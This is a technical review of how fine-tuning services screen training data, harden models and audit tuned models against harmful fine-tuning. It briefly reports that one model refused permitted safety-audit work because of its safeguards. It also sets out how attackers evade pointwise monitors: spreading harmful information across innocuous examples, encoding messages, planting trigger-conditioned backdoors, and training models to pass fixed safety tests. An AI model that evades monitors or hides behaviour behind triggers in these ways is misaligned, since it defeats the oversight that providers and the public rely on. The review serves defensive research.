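Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call a check pointwise if it judges each training example or each conversation separately. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a typical dataset filter, a classifier gives each example *x* a harm score *s*(*x*) and flags the example if the score is above a threshold *t*. The provider rejects the file if there are too many flags:

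reject if (number of examples with *s*(*x*) > *t*) > *k*

When the tuned model is in use, a monitor can apply the same *s* to a user's question and the model's answer. It usually blocks the answer after a single flag, which amounts to setting *k* to zero. A training example is also a question with an answer, so one classifier can check both the training data and the model's answers in use.

Counting flags ignores how the examples relate to each other, even though it seems to judge the file as a whole. If every score is below *t*, the count is zero, whether the file has ten examples or 50,000. To find the sabotaged coding assistant's hidden rule, for example, a reviewer would have to compare the target firm's programs with other firms'.

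### What providers screen before training

OpenAI screens the training set automatically when a job starts, and screens the test set too. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, providers usually reject a dataset that contains too much flagged content.

*Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the message that accompanies a rejection. The message says that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to produce outputs that would. Davies and colleagues take this to mean that OpenAI checks each example separately and rejects a file when too many fail, although the second reason could involve judging the file as a whole. The customer had already run the data through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing, and had trained GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble. If that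 account is accurate, OpenAI checks data for its newer models more strictly than the public tool does, and outsiders can't use the tool to predict which files the service will accept.

OpenAI is ending fine-tuning, so its filter will soon have little training data left to check. OpenAI says it stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and, on 2 July, from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. After the last jobs in January, tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so monitoring their use will still matter.

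Microsoft's check has no category for fraud or computer crime. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quotes a rejection message listing 70 violations under violence and referring the customer to line numbers. This suggests that Microsoft judges the file line by line. Ayala's organisation had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but Microsoft sets the thresholds for tuning separately.

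The clearest evidence of Amazon's checks comes from researchers whose openly harmful files it rejected. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* is more general and states that Amazon "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find activity that breaks its terms.

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found no moderation of training data on Google's Vertex AI. Google Cloud's July 2026 instructions cover the process from choosing a model to testing the result and don't mention screening content. Google may screen files without announcing it, and finding out would require a new test like the one Murphy and colleagues ran.

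### What these checks catch

Classifiers are good at recognising openly harmful text. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Llama Guard, a free classifier from Meta, flagged 87 of 100 openly harmful training examples. It flagged only seven of 100 disguised harmful examples, and none in three sets of harmless-looking examples.

Even an imperfect filter forces attackers to disguise their data, and disguised data may do less damage, as it did to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Murphy and colleagues suggest making the filter more sensitive for models that are easier to corrupt.

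A filter can also flag the wrong examples. When Egler and colleagues ran their attack datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, the tool flagged nothing in most of them. In another dataset, it flagged harmless passages, including a reflection on death, but none of the examples that carried the attack.

Monitoring the model in use gives the provider a second chance to catch misuse. A customer who has removed a model's safeguards still has to ask it for something harmful, and the model usually answers in plain language. Davies and colleagues point out that two common attacks, hiding harmful examples among harmless ones and choosing harmless data that weakens refusals, do not evade such monitoring.

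Tuning also leaves the monitor itself unchanged. For a harmful request,

*P*(harmful answer gets through) = *P*(model answers) × *P*(filter misses the answer)

Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the untuned model answers 2% of harmful requests, 0.2% get through. If tuning raises the model's rate to 95%, 9.5% get through. That is nearly 50 times as many, even though the filter's miss rate hasn't changed, because the model now rarely refuses. A safety case that relied on both refusals and the filter would have to be recalculated without the refusals. It would also need a measured miss rate, since the output filter in Kazdan and colleagues' experiments missed far more than 10%.

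The calculation assumes that the filter recognises the tuned model's answers as well as it recognises the original model's, but a customer can train the model to write answers that the filter doesn't recognise. Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that covert tuning could get harmful content past a provider's checks. However, the exchanges looked odd enough for a monitor built by Davies and colleagues to block about two-thirds to three-quarters of them.

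### Why a better classifier is not enough

That result might suggest that providers only need better classifiers. Davies and colleagues argue that no pointwise check can be sufficient, however good it is. Their argument has two premises:

1. Some harmless requests may contain harmful text. For example, a forum moderator may ask a model whether a threatening message breaks the rules.
2. Harmless answers vary naturally. A model can answer the same question in different words, or choose a different example that is just as good.

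Under the first premise, harmful material can reach the model without breaking any rule, and under the second, the model's answers can convey something besides their plain meaning. Examples that are harmless one by one can therefore carry harmful information together. A good classifier would correctly give each example a low score, because an honest customer could have submitted it.

OpenAI's service accepted training data of this kind. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then correctly answered 82% to 100% of held-out multiple-choice questions on forbidden subjects, even with the researchers' own monitors in place.

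A provider could try to make the first premise false by banning harmful text from training files. This would shut out customers such as Ayala, who said the flagged lines were essential for building a classifier. The ban also wouldn't be enough, because when Davies and colleagues trained models on data with no harmful text, the attack still worked, though usually less well. The provider would also have to ban harmful text from users' requests. That's impractical for a general service but reasonable for some products, such as a furniture shop's assistant, which doesn't need to process questions about explosives.

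The second premise is harder to avoid. An untuned model could reword every answer before the user sees it, which would remove much of the variation in phrasing. But rewording would also remove the house style that many customers pay for, and it would leave differences in content, such as which of several good examples the model chose.

### From multiple choice to detailed help

The argument shows that some harmful information can get through, but a safety case also depends on how much. Davies and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, 61 on improvised explosives and 39 on copyright violation. They kept only questions to which several leading models gave the same answer, so the high scores show that GPT-4o could pass on information it already had, not that it had learned anything new.

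Someone using multiple choice also has to supply the possible answers, which limits how much a novice can learn. The limit is weaker than it might seem, because 20 choices among four options can distinguish 4<sup>20</sup>, or about a trillion, possibilities. A person who knew what to ask could learn a lot from short answers, for instance about why a procedure had failed.

Detailed instructions are much longer. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a page of 3,000 letters would take about 1,500 answers at two bits each. Errors would also build up. The best score on the explosives questions was 98.4%. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, the chance of getting 100 answers in a row right would be about 20%. The reader might notice and correct some of the mistakes, and longer answers could carry more than two bits.

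Davies and colleagues outline a way to extend the attack to free-form answers, but they left testing it to future work and expected that quality might suffer. They also don't consider their attack the most practical one. It is therefore unclear whether long, detailed help can get past pointwise checks in this way. A developer can't assume that this is impossible, but the demonstration doesn't show that a customer could obtain a full weapons protocol unnoticed.

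### Checks across many examples or conversations

A provider could instead look for patterns across examples. The training file is the easiest place to start, because the provider has the whole file before training begins and nobody is waiting for an immediate answer.

The amount of data makes it hard to find patterns that span several examples. A file with 50,000 examples contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and a pattern may be visible only across dozens of examples. Statistical software can search for patterns without comparing every pair, but it will find many innocent ones. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) notes that customers often tune a model to make its answers follow a set format. Honest files therefore contain many deliberate patterns. Other patterns appear by chance. If the software tests 10,000 possible patterns and each has a 1% chance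 of appearing by accident, it will report about 100 in a harmless file.

An attacker can also make the pattern harder to see by varying it. Davies and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could learn a more varied version of their attack with little loss of accuracy. A small sample of the varied data would reveal less, but they did not test this version against a detector that examines many examples together, so it is unclear how much the variety protects an attacker.

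Once a model is in use, providers can add up the results of separate checks. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. It may also block individual users. OpenAI currently concentrates on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

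Adding up risk ratings across requests works against customers who keep asking for dangerous help, but it still depends on rating each request separately, so it misses a customer whose requests are all rated low-risk. Blocking individual users also depends on the customer labelling each one with a stable identifier. OpenAI recommends this but does not require it, and a malicious reseller has little reason to label users honestly.

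Privacy limits how much text a provider can compare. Microsoft doesn't store training data as part of its safety evaluation. Amazon generally gives its operators no access to what Bedrock customers send and receive, and stores inputs and outputs for abuse detection only with certain models. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, Amazon may run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of customised Nova models and look for recurring behaviour in the results, but it doesn't store the inputs or outputs themselves.

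A provider that stores the classifier's results but deletes the text can still spot an account that triggers the classifier every day, but it can't look for patterns in text that the classifier labeled harmless. It could compute and keep other statistics before deleting the text, but it would have to choose them before knowing what an attack looks like. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want a service that keeps no logs, and a malicious customer can ask for the same terms.

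Providers can group a tuned model's traffic together because the model belongs to one customer, whereas a customer may spread ordinary requests over many accounts. Passing a page of instructions through 1,500 short answers might then stand out, even if each exchange looked innocent.

### When the customer supplies a grader

A dataset filter may have no answers to check in a reinforcement fine-tuning job. The same list of questions about headaches could train a careful medical assistant or a dangerous one, depending on which answers the grader rewards. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* lists correctness, structure and tone among the things a customer can reward.

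OpenAI screens the prompts, and in 2025 Microsoft also required automatic screening of the training set. OpenAI's *Graders* explains how to write and test a grader but describes no check on whether its purpose is harmful. Microsoft's June 2026 guide mentions no screening of prompts or graders. The companies may run checks they don't describe. But a check on the prompts alone would be weak, because OpenAI lets customers reuse a file once it has passed, and the same prompts can teach a model something quite different with another grader.

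The type of grader determines how much a provider could learn by inspecting it. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes two of the four types below.

| Type of grader | Offered by | What the provider could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a stored answer | OpenAI, Microsoft | The stored answers, much as in a supervised dataset |
| Language model with the customer's instructions | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon | The instructions, which are in ordinary language |
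| Customer's own code | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon | The code, though its purpose may be unclear |
| Program on a remote server | Microsoft, in private preview | The answers sent out and the scores returned |

A language model used as a grader may provide some protection by accident because, unlike ordinary code, it might refuse to score harmful answers. OpenAI's *Alpha* reference for graders lists a refusal by the grading model as a possible error.

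The provider could learn what a grader rewards, without understanding how it works, by running a classifier on the highest-scoring answers during training. This would work even if the grader runs on someone else's server. The provider would have to repeat the check throughout the job, because the model's answers change as it learns. The check would catch a grader that rewards openly harmful answers but, like other pointwise checks, would miss harm spread across answers that each look innocent.

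According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, OpenAI also required organisations to be verified before they could use reinforcement fine-tuning, and someone on the account had to upload photographs of their ID and face. This makes it harder to use the service anonymously, but a verified customer can still write a harmful grader.

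## Limiting what the training itself can change

Even if a customer's file passes every content check, the provider still runs the training. It can limit the number of updates and the learning rate, choose which weights may change, add safety training to every job, and correct the tuned model before the customer uses it. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control, because an attacker can train the downloaded model for as long as they like and with any method.

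Providers disclose little about whether they use any of these methods. Most of the evidence comes from academic tests on small open models, in which researchers play both the provider and the attacker.

### Simple limits

A provider could start by capping the learning rate. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, 90% of them school mathematics problems and 10% harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the model new harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers.

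| Learning rate | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 14.8% | 47.7% |
| 0.000005 | 27.6% | 64.7% |
| 0.00005 | 43.2% | 8.7% |

Banning the highest rate would do little harm to honest customers, since that rate also ruined the model for mathematics. Capping training at the lowest rate would roughly halve the harmful answers, but also take away much of what the customer is paying for.

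Limiting the amount of training involves a similar trade-off. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama-2-7B already hardened against harmful data with an earlier method, Booster. A fifth of the training examples were harmful. As the training set grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, harmful answers rose from 1.6% to 44.5%, while accuracy in mathematics rose from 13.3% to 19.9%.

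Limiting how far the weights can move does not reliably stop harmful fine-tuning. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) held a model's weights to less than half the distance they would move in ordinary tuning. Harmful answers still rose from 8% to 73% between the 60th and 600th updates, although the distance hardly changed. They also restricted training to a tiny, randomly chosen part of a LoRA adapter, and the harmful behaviour returned in every trial. A large model has so many weights that many different small changes can produce the same behaviour, so freezing a few weights doesn't stop an attack.

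### Adding safety to the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the loss on the customer's examples and nothing else. A provider can add a second term:

total loss = customer loss + *λ* × safety loss

The safety loss rises as the model moves away from refusing harmful requests, and *λ* sets how much this loss counts relative to the customer's task. The most direct version mixes refusal training into the customer's fine-tuning job. A method called Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on refusal examples, and discourages large changes to the model's weights.

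The provider can't choose those examples by looking at the subject of the customer's file. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tuned a coding model on 300 harmful examples that weren't specific to programming. In three tests, the model then answered 92% to 98% of requests for malicious code, more than it did after training on harmful programming examples.

Another version penalises changes to the first words of an answer, which usually determine whether the model refuses. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this reduced the average share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 25.1%. It can interfere with tasks that have very short answers, because the protected opening may be the whole answer. When Liu and colleagues tuned a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, the same protection lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 87.8%.

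Safety Anchor works on the model's internal activity instead. Before the job starts, the provider gives the original model a few harmful requests and records the activity of its last layer just before it begins to answer. During training, the safety loss is the average, over those requests *x*, of

‖*h*(*x*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)‖²

where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the recorded activity and *h* is the current activity. Lu and colleagues set *λ* to 50, so a squared distance of 0.1 adds 5 to the loss, more than a token with a probability of 5% would. A single recorded request protected the model about as well as eight, apparently because different harmful requests produce similar activity in the last layer. Applying the same penalty two layers earlier left harmful answers at 55.9%, compared with 5.8% at the last layer, because the later layers could undo its effect.

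Safety Anchor and the penalty on first words both protect the start of an answer, but Kazdan and colleagues' attack had already shown that a model can open with a refusal and then comply. Tian and colleagues found the same problem after ordinary tuning on harmful data. For 32 requests, the tuned model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal, but it still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

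Their own method, SafeHold, therefore also trains the model to finish its refusals:

total loss = customer loss + 0.6 × *D* + 1.0 × *R*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned and original models' probabilities for the first token, and *R* is the average loss on the tokens of a complete standard refusal. The provider calculates both from the same eight harmful requests at every update.

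Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold on five open models, using training files in which every example was harmful. Without a defence, the tuned models answered 95.1% of requests for malicious code on average. The figure was 71.9% with *D* alone, 43.3% with *R* alone and 23.1% with both. The untuned models had answered 52.0%, so tuning with both made them safer than before. The result depended on the balance between *D* and *R*. Halving the weight on *R* raised one model's rate from 34.8% to 69.7%.

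### Making harmful examples count for less

Antibody leaves the customer's data in place but reduces the influence of examples that the model would normally refuse. For each example in a batch, the service compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a standard refusal. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues tested,

weight = (*P*(answer) / *P*(refusal)) / (sum of the same ratio over the batch)

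Suppose a batch contains a math problem whose answer is 100 times as probable as a refusal, and a harmful request whose answer is a tenth as probable as a refusal. Their weights are 100/100.1 and 0.1/100.1, so the harmful example contributes about 0.1% of the update.

The provider also prepares the model before any customer uses it, so that harmful examples produce smaller updates. In the main test, 23.9% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning. The first part of the preparation reduced this to 13.0%, and adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%. A further preparation step, which keeps the model likely to refuse after a simulated attack, reduced it to 1.2%.

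These weights are relative and always add up to 1, so a batch made up entirely of harmful examples still has its full effect on the model. In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues used files in which at most 25% of the examples were harmful. Harmless-looking examples would also get ordinary weights, even if the whole attack consisted of them, because nothing in them would trigger a refusal.

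Surgery changes how the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others, distribute their attention. Heads often concentrate on one token, usually the first. Surgery penalises any head that concentrates more on that token when the model reads harmful answers than when it reads refusals. Even when the customer's training file contained no harmful examples, Surgery reduced the share of harmful answers after tuning from 15.1% to 5.5%, so it could also help a careless customer.

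### How well the methods work

The table compares each defence with ordinary fine-tuning. The task is school mathematics in the first three rows and a general programming test in the last, where the training file contained no legitimate task.

| Defence | Model | Harmful share of file | Harmful answers, ordinary tuning | Harmful answers, with defence | Task score, ordinary tuning | Task score, with defence |
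|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Surgery | Llama-3-8B | 10% | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Safety Anchor | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 71.1% | 5.6% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| SafeHold | Average of five | 100% | 95.1% | 23.1% | 38.2% | 48.4% |

The defences only slightly reduced performance on the customer's task in these tests. Antibody did worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions, which may be closer to what many businesses submit. With that data, 24.2% of the model's answers were still harmful, and its score on the task fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. Antibody also lengthened each tuning job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. Surgery added 0.05 hours to a 0.19-hour job, and Safety Anchor added about 7% to the computation.

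The rows do not show which defence is best. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) examined 24 recent defences and found that over 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Lisa's results also vary widely with the setting. With the same mathematics task and Llama models of similar size, 5.9% of answers were still harmful in the Antibody study, 14.8% in the Surgery study and 40.4% in the Safety Anchor study.

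Safety Anchor did far worse when Tian and colleagues tried it on their own models, where the average rate was 73.1%. Their training files were entirely harmful, and their learning rate was 20 times that of the original study. Either difference might explain the failure, but a provider could directly control only the learning rate.

A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the defence has broken the model. In the same tests, Lisa left one model repeating the word "that" instead of answering, and the scoring counted such output as a failed attack.

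### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also try to undo the damage after training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Antidote, which removes the weights that contribute most to harmful answers. Other methods blend some of the tuned model's layers with the original's, or remove the part of an adapter's change that conflicts with safety. Another repair restores the original refusal direction, as researchers did with a medical model.

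Repair appeals to providers because it depends less on the settings the customer chose. It also suits a closed service, since an attacker with open weights could skip it. But repair has to separate the damage from the changes the customer wanted, after training has mixed them together. In Tian and colleagues' tests, SafeMERGE, one of the blending methods, reduced malicious-code answers only from 95.1% to 82.8%. A method that combined protection during training with a separate repair afterwards reduced them to 49.8%.

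### Does the protection last?

Many defences, including Booster, harden the model before any customer uploads data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the provider has to make the model resistant without knowing what data will arrive or how much of it will be harmful. These defences need no control over later training, so publishers of open models can use them too.

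In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of protection survives longer training. They reviewed 15 defences and found two main strategies: stopping the model from learning harmful behaviour, and making it lose its general abilities if someone trains it on harmful data. In every case, the developer prepares for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run.

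The researchers applied six of the defences to four open models of seven or eight billion weights. They trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.528.

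The increase was not equally serious in every run. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with a general ability score of only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. In some other runs, the model became more harmful but also less capable, which would make it less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the results went in the same direction in 72 runs, which is hard to attribute to chance.

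The attacker in the study holds the weights and decides when to stop training. On a fine-tuning service, the provider decides, so it can test a defence against the largest training job it sells and refuse anything larger. This removes the attacker's main advantage, but only if the limit is low enough. The attack trained the model on 27,000 examples, counting repeats, while OpenAI's service has accepted files with up to 50,000. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness was already rising during the first epoch. A provider that relied only on hardening its model in advance might have to sell much smaller jobs than it does now.

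A penalty that the provider applies at every update remains in place when training runs longer. Zloczower and colleagues excluded defences that need this kind of control. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful answers with SafeHold fell from 36.3% after 300 updates to 23.1% after 600. Lu and colleagues found that Safety Anchor held for 50 epochs. These results give reason to hope that a service can avoid the erosion seen in open models, but they don't show that it will under a different attack or in a much longer job.

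### Tuning the same model again

A limit on each job does not cap the total change to the model if the customer can tune the result again. Ten jobs of 600 updates, for example, allow 6,000. Li and colleagues warn that a defence applied at one stage may fail against an attack at a later stage, and a second job gives the customer another chance to make such an attack.

The provider also has to decide which model to use as the reference for safety. Suppose Safety Anchor allows the activity to move by at most a distance *ε* during one job. If each new job takes the latest tuned model as its reference, the total movement after *k* jobs can be as much as

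*k* × *ε*

If every job uses the original model as its reference, the limit stays at *ε*. Successive jobs can also weaken Antibody, because it identifies harmful examples by the model's tendency to refuse them. If the first job weakens that tendency, the second will give harmful examples more weight.

A provider could avoid some of this by keeping the original model as a permanent reference and counting all the training a model has received, including in earlier versions. It could also refuse to tune a model twice. It would still have to account for customers who switch training methods, for example through Google's option to follow supervised tuning with a reinforcement job. Nguyen and colleagues leave preference tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning to future work, although Yoon and colleagues' 2026 attack on OpenAI's service used preference tuning. A defence built for one kind of training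 could therefore fail against another kind that the same provider sells.

### What the tests leave out

The tests of Antibody, Surgery, Safety Anchor and SafeHold used open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. A leading closed model is much larger and has had different safety training, so it may be easier or harder to protect. Outsiders cannot find out, because they cannot change the training code of a commercial service. A developer could run the tests itself, and would need to before citing any of these percentages in a safety case.

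The attackers in these studies also mostly used standard harmful datasets and did not adapt to the defence. Computer security researchers distrust such results because defences often fail against attacks designed to defeat them. A provider could test for this by telling its red team how the defence works before it submits training jobs.

Lu and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. After ordinary tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 65.7% of requests with the trigger and 3.2% of those without it. The Safety Anchor defence reduced the first figure to 4.7%. This is encouraging, but the trigger only made the model answer requests it would normally refuse. A defence that preserves refusals may not stop the coding assistant that sabotages one firm's programs.

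These methods also don't prevent capability uplift, because they aim to preserve refusals while letting the model learn its task. If the task is finding security flaws or troubleshooting laboratory work, a successful defence will let the model get better at it. The model may still refuse an openly harmful request, but anyone who gets past the refusal, or words the request innocently, can use the new skill.

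## Testing the tuned model before it is served

A provider can test the model after training and decline to serve it if it is unsafe. The provider doesn't need to know whether the customer is malicious or careless.

### What providers test

When a fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. A log in a customer's forum post, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, suggests that the test mainly checks whether the model still refuses.

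Microsoft uses software to hold simulated conversations with the tuned model, as it does when testing base models. The tests measure violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the model produces too much harmful content in any of these categories, Microsoft blocks it and doesn't charge for the training. A customer who pauses a job can deploy the partly trained model only after Microsoft has run safety evaluations on it.

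These categories fit everyday content moderation better than the severe harms that a safety case mostly addresses. The table shows the closest category for each of four severe harms, based on the companies' descriptions.

| Harm | Closest OpenAI category | Closest Microsoft category |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Illicit acts, or advice that breaks OpenAI's policies | Possibly violence |
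| Help with a cyber attack | Illicit acts | None |
| Code sabotaged for one client | None | None |
| New skill at finding security flaws | None | None |

OpenAI's example of illicit content is a phrase like "how to shoplift". The same category includes weapons, and the threshold applies to the category as a whole. Suppose a hypothetical category has 100 test requests, five of them about weapons, and the provider tolerates ten failures. A model that answers all five weapons requests and refuses the rest passes easily.

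OpenAI's guide doesn't give the test questions or thresholds, but some evidence suggests that the test is lenient. In April 2026, OpenAI served the four models that Yoon and colleagues had tuned, which answered between 55% and 82% of harmful requests without any trigger or special wording. On GPT-4o, the attack also outperformed older attacks on four other public sets of harmful requests, so the result doesn't depend on one set of questions. Either the models passed OpenAI's evaluation or OpenAI didn't apply it to them.

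### Why a fixed test misses conditional behaviour

Stricter thresholds would catch models like those, but not a model that behaves badly only when someone asks in a particular way. Let *a* be the share of harmful answers when the right condition is present, *b* the share when it is absent, and *π* the share of test prompts that happen to meet the condition. Then

measured rate = *π* × *a* + (1 − *π*) × *b*

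If *a* is 90%, *b* is 2% and one test prompt in 1,000 meets the condition, the measured rate is 2.09%. No practical test could distinguish that from 2%. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because *π* stays the same.

Finding the trigger condition automatically is hard too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a public competition to recover triggers from models. One family of search methods found about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences.

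Attackers can also train a model to pass a fixed test. As *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) points out, they can train it to refuse the requests in a known benchmark and still comply with new ones.

### An agent that investigates each job

Egler and colleagues tried to solve this problem by adapting the test to each job. Their auditing agent is Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, with instructions to investigate a tuning job and no extra training. It can use six tools:

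- It can read the training file one example at a time.
- It can have a cheaper model summarise the whole file in blocks of 100 examples and report anything suspicious.
- It can send the same prompt to the original and tuned models and compare the answers.
- It can run a fixed benchmark of 330 harmful requests.
- It can run the same benchmark in a form tailored to the job, for example with a suspected trigger added to every request.
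- It can write and run short programs, for instance to decode an answer.

The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, then writes a report and scores the job's risk from 0 to 10. The provider sets a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as malicious. When the agent had only the training file and access to both models, an audit took about 24 steps and several minutes. It cost about $1, while the tuning job itself cost $120 on average.

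The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks, and all eight had got past OpenAI's defences. Two of these attacks taught the model to comply under particular standing instructions, and two taught it to exchange encoded harmful messages. One used insecure programs to cause emergent misalignment, and another used insecure programs that appeared only with a trigger. Of the last two, one hid a few attack examples in a large harmless file, and the other trained the model on number lists from a misaligned teacher.

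The five legitimate jobs used everyday instructions, general examples of helpful answers, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code requested for teaching. Several involved sensitive subjects or weakened the model's refusals, so they were not easy cases.

For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of legitimate jobs. With all six tools and a threshold of 9, it flagged 56.2% of the attack audits and 1% of the legitimate ones. It caught every attack at least once. In the best cases, it explained how the attack worked, then confirmed its explanation by getting a harmful answer from the tuned model. It also learned the codes from the training examples and used them to question the model.

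The table shows how the detection rate changed with the tools and with the share of false alarms that the provider accepts.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Fixed benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questioning, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
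| File, questioning, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| File, questioning, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questioning, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was almost useless without the training file, because the agent had nothing to guide its questions. Tailoring the benchmark to the fine-tuning job raised the detection rate with no false positives from 1.9% to 45.3%, which is strong evidence for doing so. The summary let the agent find the attack examples hidden in a large file.

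Attacks that left few signs in the file were harder to catch, and the agent did worst on the number lists. It gave some of its highest scores to the model with a trigger, but Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's original training data already included descriptions of such "sleeper agents". If so, the agent might do worse against a backdoor that nobody has written about.

In a second version of the system, ten agents investigated a job separately, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. With only the training file and access to both models, this raised detection without false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Ten audits would cost at least $10, less than a tenth of the cost of the average tuning job.

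Results also depended on which model did the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B was worse at getting the tuned models to show their harmful behaviour. The researchers couldn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to discuss dangerous weapons or coded messages.

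### How reliable the 1% is

The 1% false positive rate comes from one flagged audit out of 100. Even if the audits were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

The 100 audits were not independent, because they covered only five models, each audited 20 times. Repeating an audit shows how consistently the agent judges one job, but very little about how it would judge other customers' jobs. Suppose that 10% of honest customers submit a kind of data that the agent always flags. A random sample of five jobs would contain none of that data 59% of the time. The true rate of false alarms among ordinary customers could also be lower than 1%, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

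The results in the table depend heavily on a few audits. Adding the summary to the tailored benchmark seemed to reduce detection at 1% false positives from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding the ability to run programs seemed to raise it to 56.2%. The tools themselves probably didn't make that much difference. Scores go no higher than 10, so two or three very high scores for legitimate jobs can leave no useful threshold that meets the 1% limit. The researchers also picked the threshold and the best set of tools using the same audits that produced the 56.2%, which tends to inflate the result.

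The sets of tools rank differently on a measure that doesn't depend on one threshold. The probability that a randomly chosen audit of an attack scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a legitimate fine-tuning job was 81.1% with all six tools, 84.9% with the training file alone, and 86.5% with the file, questioning and the tailored benchmark.

Which flags are mistakes is also debatable. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Training on everyday instructions had weakened another model's refusals. The agent gave the protein model high scores because it judged the model's answers to be false medical information. A provider that wants to identify malicious customers should count all of these as false positives, but one that wants to keep unsafe models out of use might be right to block some of them. Egler and colleagues add that a skilled enough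 agent can get harmful answers even from a harmless model, so better investigation may produce more false alarms.

A provider could measure the agent's false positive rate far better than outside researchers can. If nearly all of its past customers were honest, the provider could run the agent on thousands of their jobs, and the share flagged would be close to the false positive rate. If the agent flagged none of 300 randomly chosen legitimate jobs, the provider could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%.

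### Newer auditors

Newer models are better at recognising the older attacks. Yoon and colleagues asked several models from 2026 to look for malicious intent in the training data from five attacks. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged every example from three older attacks. Two of those three were the attacks in Egler and colleagues' study that used special standing instructions. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing.

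However, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the same auditors to flag the data from Yoon and colleagues' own attack, and it did so only 8% of the time. None of the auditors flagged a weaker, older attack. The comparison included no honest customers' files, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such an auditor would raise.

These auditors only read the training data. An agent that could also question the tuned model would have found the problem quickly, because that model answers harmful requests in plain language. No auditor can be expected to infer malicious intent from a file that an honest customer might also submit, but the provider can measure how training changed the model, then block or repair the model.

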